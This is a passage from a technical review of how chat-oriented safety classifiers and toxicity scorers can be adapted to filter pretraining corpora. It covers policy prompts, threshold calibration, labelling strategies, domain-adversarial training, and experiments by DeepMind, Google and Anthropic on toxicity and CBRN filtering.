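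Arnett and colleagues therefore built their own tools. They assembled ToxicCommons, a dataset labelled for violence and for discrimination by race or origin, gender or sex, religion, and disability. They used it to train Celadon, a classifier small enough to run on a large corpus. They also argue for weighing the safety gained by filtering against the amount of text left for training.

Celadon was built to classify documents, and it avoids most of the problems a chat guard model would have with old books. However, its five categories don't cover dangerous knowledge.

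## Ways to adapt a chat classifier to documents

The lightest way to adapt a chat classifier to documents is to rewrite its instructions and policy, and the next lightest is to reset its threshold. Training it further on labelled documents takes more work. The most thorough option is to keep only the method used to build the classifier and generate new training data in the form of documents.

### Rewriting the prompt and policy

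Llama Guard's prompt assumes a conversation throughout. A developer can remove that assumption without changing the model's weights:

1. Replace the instruction to check messages with an instruction to judge a text, and delete the "User" and "Agent" labels.
2. Rewrite each rule so that it describes what a text contains. "Should not help people make chemical weapons" might become "contains quantities, reaction conditions or steps for making a chemical weapon."
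3. List what to keep, such as news, history and safety data sheets that lack those details.
4. Add a few examples to the prompt. Inan and colleagues used two to four per category and included harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

This policy would keep the history page about a gas attack in the corpus. It would remove the old chemistry paper, provided the classifier recognised the product.

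Llama Guard may not closely follow a policy rewritten for documents. Inan and colleagues trained it to ignore categories missing from the prompt, but they didn't change the definitions of the remaining categories, so it had little training on new definitions. It also had no training on prompts without speakers. This may be why changing the prompt raised its score only modestly on OpenAI's moderation test.

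OpenAI has since released two open-weight guard models trained to apply whatever policy the developer writes. They reason through the policy before giving a verdict, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the software documented in Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy goes into the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the model ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The input can be any text, so a document doesn't have to be presented as a chat message. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model's download page, lists offline labelling among the intended uses.

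On OpenAI's moderation test, both models reached an F1 of 0.829, compared with 0.804 and 0.787 for the general-purpose models they came from. OpenAI used its own internal policies, which probably suit the test's labels better than another company's would. In a harder internal test, the models had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%.

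OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models, and that the models use a lot of compute. For its internal version, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the larger model examines. A corpus developer could do the same, much as O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist to decide which documents their classifier would score.

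### How well guard models follow unfamiliar policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested this on 1,000 invented conversations. A model received a conversation and a written policy and had to name every rule the conversation broke. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The hardest policies have about 33 rules written in the vocabulary of a fictional framework, so that a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety.

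The researchers ran some models in two ways, giving them either the whole policy or one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions attached. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model named exactly the right rules:

| Model | Input | Independent rules | With exceptions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
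| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard | One rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

An answer counts as wrong if it gets even one rule wrong, so these figures understate how well the models would work as corpus filters, which only have to classify each document as keep or remove. Still, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% matters because a good corpus policy consists largely of exceptions for news, history, medicine and fiction. Giving the model one rule at a time nearly solved this problem for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it requires a separate run for every rule. A developer who wants to remove only one kind of harm could use less compute by writing a very short policy.

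The errors that Zhang and colleagues found would also occur with documents. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook claims that the chatbot had quoted or denied for claims the chatbot endorsed. Mendu and colleagues found the same confusion with reporting pages. Models also applied exceptions too readily, matching one phrase and overlooking context that ruled the exception out. A filter might therefore keep a dangerous page because it opens like a news story.

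Other guard models also accept written policies, to varying degrees. *RePolicy* (2026) classes DynaGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian as accepting them, and Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard as using predefined categories. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports strong results on rules the model hadn't seen in training, but Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the rules in that test resemble "Never use emojis." This may explain why DynaGuard does poorly in the table.

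Feng, Ding and colleagues (*AdaGuard*, 2026) trained guard models on policies of 1 to 100 rules, using paired examples in which a small change to the policy or the behaviour changes the verdict. Their models judge the recorded actions of AI agents, so a developer would have to test them on documents.

### Resetting the threshold

A better policy doesn't tell the developer where to set the threshold. A score of 0.5 can mean something very different in a corpus than in a chat, partly because harmful text is rarer there. Suppose that one chat message in ten is harmful, and that half of the messages scoring 0.5 are harmful. By Bayes' rule:

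odds of harm at that score = overall odds of harm × likelihood ratio

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more often harmful items get that score than harmless ones do. In the chat data, the overall odds of harm are 1 to 9 and the odds at a score of 0.5 are 1 to 1, so the ratio at that score is 9. If 0.3% of the documents in a corpus are harmful, the same ratio gives odds of about 0.027, so only 2.6% of the documents scoring 0.5 would be harmful.

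A developer could correct for the base rate with this formula alone. But the ratio will probably also change, because the classifier is scoring documents instead of chats, and the developer needs labelled documents to measure the change.

A random sample contains few harmful documents. When Markov and colleagues labelled a random sample of text from OpenAI's customers, 0.09% of it concerned self-harm, so 10,000 labelled texts would include about nine. It is more efficient to sort the corpus by classifier score and label some documents from each score range. In an invented example, a developer runs a chat classifier on 10 million documents and labels 6,500 of them, drawn from every range.

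| Score | Documents | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 20,000 | 500 | 300 | 12,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 80,000 | 500 | 50 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 400,000 | 500 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,500,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 1,900 |

The estimates add up to 29,900 harmful documents. The developer can now compare thresholds:

| Threshold | Share of corpus removed | Precision | Recall |
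|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 5.6% | 94% |

With a threshold of 0.5, a third of the harmful documents would stay in the corpus. A developer willing to lose 5% of the text would choose 0.1. The 94% recall at that threshold is uncertain because it depends on one harmful document among 5,000 low-scoring ones. That result is consistent with about 50 to 10,600 harmful documents in the lowest band, and at the upper end recall would be only 73%. Labelling more low-scoring documents would narrow the range.

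### Correcting a classifier without labels

Labelling is slow, so developers may hope to correct a classifier using unlabelled text. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, but used prompts rather than documents.

Leong first built a monitor that compares a classifier's latest scores with a reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In 86.8% of 800 test runs, it raised an alarm after the text changed and raised none in a matching run without a change. An alarm shows that the scores have changed, which doesn't necessarily mean the classifier has become less accurate. In one condition with long texts, the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from most of the examples, so the monitor was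 reacting to the harmless text around it.

The monitor's own threshold also transferred badly. On a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on representative text brought the rate down to 2.6%. Creative writing caused most of the trouble, which matters for pretraining because the corpora contain a great deal of fiction. The classifier in this test scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe before Leong removed them from the mixture.

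Leong then tried to repair the classifiers with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a cutoff so that the classifier's shortlist of possible labels includes the correct one about 90% of the time. If the shortlist holds both labels or neither, the system abstains. When the text changes, a small model learns to distinguish old text from new, and the method gives more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new text.

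For three of the four classifiers, the small model separated old from new perfectly, so every labelled example received the same minimum weight and the correction did almost nothing. On paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's shortlist contained the correct label 17.5% of the time, down from 89% before the change, and reweighting added 1.5 points. Some of that drop comes from the test design, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

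Compressing the classifier's internal representation of each text to 32 numbers improved the figure on a collection of jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the correction failed again for both, and Leong didn't test compression on other kinds of change. Web pages differ from chat messages at least as obviously as paraphrases differ from their originals, so a developer should expect the same failure and still label a sample.

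### Training on labelled documents

If a classifier gives a news report a higher harm score than the hateful speech it quotes, no threshold can remove the speech and keep the report. Further training on labelled documents can change which one scores higher.

To choose what to label, Markov and colleagues scored a large pool of text with their current classifier, then picked some items at random, some with high scores and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They labelled these items, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. About 40% of the items selected this way belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

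They also checked the labels by training one model on each half of the data and having it score the other half. If more than 30% of the disagreements they audited were labelling mistakes, they relabelled all the disagreements.

The training set also needs hard negatives, which are harmless texts that look harmful. Without them, a classifier learns shortcuts. One of OpenAI's early models gave high hate scores to text containing "#", and Markov and colleagues suspected that this was because many of their hateful examples were short tweets. The model also labelled the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. To correct such errors, the researchers generated pairs from templates such as "[subject] is selfish," filling the blank with a group of people or an object such as a black blanket.

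A classifier trained on documents could learn to rely on format instead of content. If most of the harmful examples are numbered procedures, it may learn to flag numbered procedures, as Mahato's rule-based scorer did with biology answers. Cookbooks, repair manuals and ordinary laboratory protocols would be good hard negatives for a weapons filter.

A developer also has to choose whether to fine-tune a guard model or an ordinary language model. The evidence is mixed, and it comes from chats, not documents. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard learned ToxicChat's labels from far fewer examples than plain Llama 2 and still performed better when both had the full training set. Sharma and colleagues got their best classifier from a model that had only been pretrained, but they compared it with versions that had general chat training, not with guard models.

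The guard model's earlier training probably helps most when labels are scarce, so it is the sensible place to start with a few thousand labelled documents. With tens of thousands, what it learned from chat may become a handicap. Markov and colleagues similarly found that public datasets helped at first but could hurt once they had enough labelled customer text. A developer with tens of thousands of labelled documents has enough to train both models and compare them on held-out documents. A small text classifier is also worth including in the comparison, since it takes much less compute to run, and in Mendu and colleagues' experiments the choice of starting model mattered little after training.

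Training the classifier on documents doesn't increase how much text it can process at once, and the classifier will reproduce any consistent mistakes in the labels. Training also changes its scores, so the developer has to set the threshold again.

### Generating documents instead of dialogues

Developers who follow the constitutional recipe can keep its written rules but have the language model generate training data as articles, manuals, forum posts and papers instead of questions and answers.

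Markov and colleagues at OpenAI generated self-harm examples from a template that specified the narrator, the writing level and the type of text, such as an online forum post, and filled in the blanks at random for variety. The template also required an unrelated word, such as "camera," and banned the phrase "self-harm," so a classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting the keyword. To adapt the template for a weapons filter, a developer could ask for veterinary manual chapters with and without a forbidden procedure. Each type of document should appear among both the harmful and the harmless examples, because otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise manuals instead of harmful content. Some harmful passages should also appear inside long, otherwise harmless documents, where guard models often miss them.

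Labels for synthetic examples need checking. Markov and colleagues added twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, and labelled each synthetic example according to what its prompt had asked for. This made the classifier worse, and they suspect the cause was errors in those labels. Refusals are one source of such errors. When Leong had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts, a manual check found that roughly 14% to 20% of the results were refusals. If a developer labelled those as harmful, the classifier would learn to flag refusals.

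A classifier can be trained on generated documents, which have no speakers and are closer in genre to a pretraining corpus than chats are. Generated articles are still cleaner than web pages, which contain menus, advertising and scanning errors, so this method also needs a threshold set on real documents.

### Domain-adversarial training at OpenAI

OpenAI's moderation classifier had the reverse problem: when trained only on labelled public text, it did badly on the texts that customers sent to the company's models, which were usually longer.

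Markov and colleagues tried domain-adversarial training, which uses unlabelled text from the new setting. The model has three parts:

1. A feature extractor turns each text into a list of numbers.
2. A classifier predicts the harm categories from those numbers. It learns from labelled text.
3. A critic gives each text a score based on the same numbers. It learns to make its average score on public text as different as possible from its average on customer text.

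The size of that difference is the critic's loss, *L*<sub>d</sub>. The classifier's ordinary prediction error is *L*<sub>c</sub>. The critic tries to make *L*<sub>d</sub> large, while the extractor tries to make the following sum small:

*L*<sub>c</sub> + 0.01 × *L*<sub>d</sub>

The extractor therefore learns features that predict harm but reveal little about where a text came from. Markov and colleagues kept each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01 so that it couldn't inflate the difference just by using larger weights. With that limit, the difference approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one collection would have to move to match the other.

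They used 100,000 unlabelled customer texts and compared ordinary with adversarial training on three sets of labelled data. The table gives AUPRC on customer text, averaged over three runs, for five of the eight categories:

| Category | Public text: ordinary | Public text: adversarial | Synthetic text added: ordinary | Synthetic text added: adversarial | Labelled customer text also added: ordinary | Labelled customer text also added: adversarial |
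|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

Adversarial training improved all eight categories when only public labels were available, but with 60,000 labelled customer texts it improved five and slightly hurt three. Customer labels usually helped much more than adversarial training. For self-harm, ordinary training with customer labels reached 0.621, while adversarial training without them reached 0.296. Graphic violence was the exception, because adversarial training without customer labels (0.507) beat ordinary training with them (0.443).

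Markov and colleagues suspect that the method hurt some categories because the model couldn't learn features that worked well for both kinds of text. Different base rates may be another reason. More than half of the replies in Llama Guard's training data are unsafe, whereas only a few percent of web pages are. If the extractor has to make the two collections look alike on average, it may have to represent some harmless pages like harmful chats.

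A developer could try the method on documents, using labelled chats in place of the public text and unlabelled web pages in place of the customer text. This would take little extra work, since the corpus already contains plenty of unlabelled pages. OpenAI's results suggest that detection would improve most for rare harms.

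## Pretraining experiments that filtered with comment-toxicity scores

Before guard models existed, developers filtered pretraining corpora with classifiers borrowed mostly from comment moderation. Comments are short and often reply to someone, so they resemble chat messages more than web pages. Researchers trained language models on the filtered text and measured the results, a step missing from all the guard-model tests described so far.

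### From comment sections to web corpora

The most widely used of these tools was the free Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built with the company's Counter Abuse Technology team. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) dates its launch to 2017 and traces its origins to a collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. By February 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. That definition fits a pretraining corpus poorly because most web pages are not part of a discussion.

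Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 29 of which used it to filter pretraining data. The survey also cites evidence that the service scores only the first 501 characters of its input, an undocumented limit. If so, a developer who submitted whole pages would have filtered them by roughly their first 80 words. Mendu and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting pages into chunks, and measured an F1 of only 0.63 for Perspective.

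Google came closer to filtering with a guard model in its work on the chatbot model LaMDA. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) note in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that Google used LaMDA's own safety classifiers to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue sampled from its pretraining data. Because the text was dialogue, the classifiers didn't have to process documents.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early attempt to change a model's training text. The researchers continued training OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 on the non-toxic part of a set of about 150,000 web documents. They also published 100,000 text openings for testing models. A model continues each opening, and Perspective scores the continuations.

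### Filtering C4 before training

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document with a Perspective score above a threshold. They used three thresholds and trained every model for the same number of steps.

The table shows the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective, and accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict a word.

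| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output after non-toxic openings | Toxic output after toxic openings | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 34.9% |

Filtering the pretraining data reduced toxic output, but the strictest filter lowered LAMBADA accuracy below the 41.9% scored by an unfiltered model with less than a third as many weights. Filtering the model's output worked better on the automatic measure. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose one. This reduced toxic output to 5% after non-toxic openings and 31% after toxic ones, but the method doesn't protect an open-weight model.

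The researchers had used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the models, so they also asked people to rate 300 continuations for each method. The ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity. The raters also found no toxicity in most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective after strong detoxification. One text that scored 0.90 described a Belgian-style ale.

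### Varying the threshold

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each to study the age, sources and filtering of pretraining data. For the toxicity experiments they used C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, code and research papers. They tried five Perspective thresholds, a list of banned words, and an inverse filter that removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

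The table shows the results on C4 as average percentage changes relative to a model trained on the whole corpus. To measure toxicity detection, the researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled datasets of offensive and hateful text and tested it on new examples. The last column covers dozens of question-answering datasets.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
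|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Perspective, 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Perspective, 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Banned words | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| Inverse filter | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Stricter filtering lowered all three measures. On the Pile, a threshold of 0.3 reduced toxic output by 31% and detection by 2.7%, both less than on C4. Perspective scored the output here too, with no human ratings to check the scores, so the reductions in toxic output are less certain than they appear in the table.

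Perspective flagged very different shares of C4 in the two studies. Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, while Longpre and colleagues lost 24% of the text at that threshold. Much of the gap probably comes from a list of banned words that C4's makers used to filter the standard version. Longpre and colleagues started from a version without that filter, and the list alone removed 21% of it. Toxic documents also tend to be long, which could contribute to the gap if one study counted documents and the other counted text. The list can't explain the whole gap, because even if every document it caught scored above 0.3, about 23% of the rest would too, whereas Welbl and colleagues found only 15% above 0.2. A developer can't safely copy a threshold from one project to another, even with the same scorer and a corpus of the same name.

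### Lost coverage of minority groups

Welbl and colleagues measured how well their models handled text by and about different groups. They used the models' loss, which is higher when a model predicts the next token less well. Filtering raised the loss on every group's text, but not equally:

- On tweets in African-American English, the unfiltered model's loss was already 5.53, against 4.77 for tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. Filtering widened the gap.
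- On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model did equally well for men and women. After filtering, it did worse for women.
- The unfiltered model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans, 3.46 to 3.68. Filtering hurt the sentences about Hispanic Americans most.

Perspective's errors probably cause part of this damage. It scored 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. When the unfiltered model continued tweets of both kinds, Perspective rated the continuations of the African-American English tweets as more toxic, but human raters found both sets about equally toxic. That comparison used only 100 continuations of each kind. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's high-scoring output and 30.2% of the output that still scored high after the strictest filter.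 A researcher who read 50 flagged continuations judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

The low thresholds made these errors matter more. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or higher, so fewer than one in a hundred of the documents removed at the 0.05 threshold scored that high. The filter was mostly deleting text that Perspective rated as probably harmless, and in that range a neutral mention of an identity may be enough to get a page removed. Welbl and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias concentrated on higher scores, because moderators normally use thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9. Filtering with a guard model at a low threshold carries the same risk.

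Even a perfect scorer might reduce coverage, though, because hateful text often names the group it attacks. To separate this effect from the scorer's bias, a researcher could train one model on text filtered by Perspective and another on text filtered by a less biased scorer that removed the same amount. Welbl and colleagues compared only Perspective thresholds, and Longpre and colleagues' toxicity experiments didn't measure effects on dialects or groups. The evidence therefore suggests that the scorer causes some of the loss, but it doesn't show how much a better scorer would prevent.

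### A weaker ability to recognise toxicity

Welbl and colleagues also trained a small toxicity classifier on the internal representations of their models. Its F1 was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most heavily filtered one. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the filtered models were still worse at detecting toxicity even after fine-tuning on thousands of toxic examples.

The drop in toxicity detection seems to come mainly from removing toxic text, whichever method is used to select it. The banned-word list only matches words, but it removed about as much of C4 as Perspective did at a threshold of 0.5, and both lowered detection by 1.8%. The smaller corpus isn't a good explanation for the drop, because detection rose by 1.8% when Longpre and colleagues applied a quality filter that discarded more than half of C4. Detection also rose when they removed the least toxic documents,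 which left a higher concentration of toxic text.

The changes are small and the measurements are noisy. On one of the detection datasets, the model trained on all of C4 scored 91.2 in the toxicity experiments and 93.1 in the quality experiments. The average gain from the inverse filter is about the same against either baseline, which makes it more credible than any single score. A more accurate document classifier probably wouldn't remove this drawback, and might make it worse by catching more of the toxic text that a model learns from.

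*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained a series of models with different amounts of toxic data, then applied several detoxification methods to each. Models trained on more toxic data classified toxic text better, and their representations of toxicity were less entangled with other features. They also produced more toxic text at first, but it was easier to reduce afterwards. One explanation is that developers can suppress a feature with less effect on other features when the model represents it separately.

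Because the experiment varied the toxic data itself, it supports the idea that removing such data has a downside of its own. But too much toxic data could make a model harder to steer, and the researchers leave the best amount for future work. They studied only toxicity and call for tests on other kinds of unwanted text. The result may not carry over to weapons knowledge, because a model that understands how to make a nerve agent has the ability the developer wanted to prevent, whereas recognising insults is useful for moderation. The benefit of including toxic data also depends on detoxification, which users of an open-weight model can undo.

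### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept undesirable text in the corpus and changed how the model learned from it. In their best method, conditional training, a scoring model rates the training text by how well it matches human preferences. The language model learns to predict text given its rating, so a developer can later ask it for highly rated text. The model still learns what toxic text is like, but learns to treat it as a separate category.

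The method reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts designed to provoke it. Models trained with it did as well on ordinary tasks as models trained in the usual way. The undesirable output included falsehoods, personal information and buggy code as well as offensive comments, so the reduction for toxicity alone may have been smaller.

Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares filtering with four other ways of using the ratings. Conditional training did best overall, though filtering did best on a programming test. On toxicity, unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to avoid low-rated text, held up better against adversarial prompts. The thesis also cites later work that got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data. This could matter for guard models, which are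 often too slow to run on a whole corpus.

Conditional training should reduce both harms of removal because the model still trains on the toxic text. But it doesn't correct the scorer. If the scorer rated African-American English as toxic, a model prompted for text rated non-toxic would probably avoid the dialect, even though it had learned to process it.

### Perspective closes at the end of 2026

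Perspective is still running in October 2026, but only for existing users, because Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool.

Researchers could already struggle to repeat old experiments because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these come from toxicity datasets and benchmarks. After the shutdown, nobody outside Google will be able to run the same filter on a new web corpus.

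The replacements have related problems. The open classifier Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and tends to flag profanity regardless of its purpose. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Hartmann and colleagues consider guard models such as Llama Guard an improvement in one respect, because developers can state their own definition of harm in the prompt. But developers rarely track changes to those prompts, so two corpora filtered with the same guard model may reflect different definitions.

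## Anthropic's pretraining experiment with a constitutional classifier

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered a pretraining corpus with a constitutional classifier, then trained language models on the remaining text. They wanted to remove information about CBRN weapons, which a comment-toxicity score would mostly miss because such text is rarely rude. Korbak and colleagues had labelled harmful documents and kept them in the training data. Chen and colleagues deleted them instead, because a model trained on labelled harmful text still learns its contents, which a jailbreak might elicit.

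### Five kinds of classifier

Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier, two of them in two versions.

Anthropic's fine-tuned constitutional classifier is a language model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text. Anthropic cites Sharma and colleagues for the method. The prompted constitutional classifier is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no extra training. Its prompt contained a CBRN constitution and instructions to flag content that broke its rules. A second version used a constitution that focused on a different aspect of CBRN.

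The holdout-loss classifier compares the perplexity of a document under two language models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. One model is an ordinary base model. The other, which Chen and colleagues call a canary model, has been exposed to harmful CBRN documents, either through fine-tuning or as examples in its prompt. If the canary predicts a document much better than the base model does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones. For example, a page on growing tomatoes might have a perplexity of 12 under both models, while a passage on producing a toxin might have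 12 under the base model and 8 under the canary. A developer using this method doesn't have to define harm in words, but the canary may also get better at predicting harmless text in the same style, such as laboratory protocols.

fastText is a much older and simpler kind of text classifier. It learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages them over the document and computes a score from the average. It can pick up vocabulary but has almost no information about how the sentences fit together.

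The last method uses a list of named entities, meaning specific names connected with CBRN weapons. It counts the matches in a document and divides by the document's length, so the score falls when a dangerous paragraph is in a long page. Ten matches make up 2% of a 500-word page but 0.1% of a 10,000-word one. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* avoids this by counting terms regardless of length.

| Classifier | Underlying model | Compute needed | F1 on the test set |
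|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Very high | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned constitutional | Small language model | Moderate | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Very high | Below 0.94 |
| fastText | None | Orders of magnitude less than the small model | Below 0.94 |
| Named entities | None | Lowest | Not measured |

Chen and colleagues left the named-entity list out of the F1 comparison because they had designed it to catch only specific harms. They judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the fine-tuned classifier instead.

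### A test set made of model answers

No labelled documents were available, so Chen and colleagues generated some. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to make the harmless documents, and had a helpful-only version of the same model answer CBRN questions from WMDP to make the harmful ones. Every document in the test was therefore a language model's answer to an exam question, which is much closer to a chatbot's reply than to a web page.

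The test set also resembles the answers to generated questions, written by a helpful-only model, on which Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier. If Chen and colleagues trained their classifier on similar answers, its F1 of 0.94 measures performance on familiar material and gives little idea of its accuracy on forum posts, patents or scanned reports.

The harmless items were also fairly easy. They all answer ordinary science questions, so the set contains no news stories about chemical attacks, no arms-control treaties and no safety data sheets. A classifier could do well by learning to tell textbook science from weapons science. The test doesn't show whether it would wrongly remove a history page about a gas attack, or miss an old chemistry paper that refers to its product only by a number.

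The labels of borderline answers are also doubtful, because each answer was labeled according to the question list it came from. Some answers to WMDP questions may be no more dangerous than a passage in a university textbook. Markov and colleagues suspected similar errors in the labels of their own synthetic examples.

With labels like these, the gap between F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94 means little. On a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, a classifier that made equally many mistakes on each kind would misclassify 40 of each at 0.96 and 60 of each at 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an advantage because versions of it had written the text it was classifying, though nobody has checked this.

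Chen and colleagues did read samples of real documents that the classifier had flagged in the corpus, and found that these matched the CBRN information they wanted to remove. This is reassuring about precision, although they don't say how many documents they read. Reading flagged documents can't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

### Accuracy on WMDP fell by a third above chance

Chen and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of examples by building the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool. Any difference in results then comes from which documents the models trained on rather than how many. Filtering would compare less favourably for a developer who had already used all the good text available and couldn't replace what the filter removed.

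WMDP's questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets 25% right. The researchers therefore measured how much of the accuracy above 25% survived the filter:

score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the model was reduced to guessing. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The score is

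(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

which is the 33% relative reduction that Anthropic advertises. In ordinary terms the fall was 2.9 percentage points.

Both accuracies have an error of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors and the two are independent, the drop is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The size of the drop is less certain, since a true reduction between about 22% and 44% would fit the data reasonably well.

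The relative figure can obscure how little the unfiltered model knew. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, an accuracy of 33.7% implies that it knows about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% implies about 8%. This is only a rough estimate, because real models also have partial knowledge, but it suggests that filtering made an already weak model somewhat weaker. The experiment can't show whether the same filter would remove a third of the knowledge from a model that could answer most of the questions.

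WMDP also doesn't cover everything the filter was meant to remove. It has questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but none on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the result is evidence only about the chemical and biological parts of CBRN.

### Effects on harmless abilities

Chen and colleagues tested five harmless abilities. They measured accuracy on all of MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions (which they call Natural Science) and on mathematics, and they measured perplexity on prose and on code. At 0.939, none of the five abilities declined significantly.

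Natural Science was the test most likely to suffer, because an overly broad filter also removes ordinary chemistry and biology. The main loss was there when the researchers made the filter more aggressive. Overall, though, the curves for prose, code, general MMLU and Natural Science showed little harm.

Mathematics was the exception, with filtering lowering performance at some thresholds and raising it at others. There is no obvious reason why removing weapons text would make a model better at mathematics, so most of this movement is probably random variation between training runs. If so, the same noise could hide a small real loss in the other curves.

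For prose and code, the researchers turned perplexity into a score that works in the same direction as the others:

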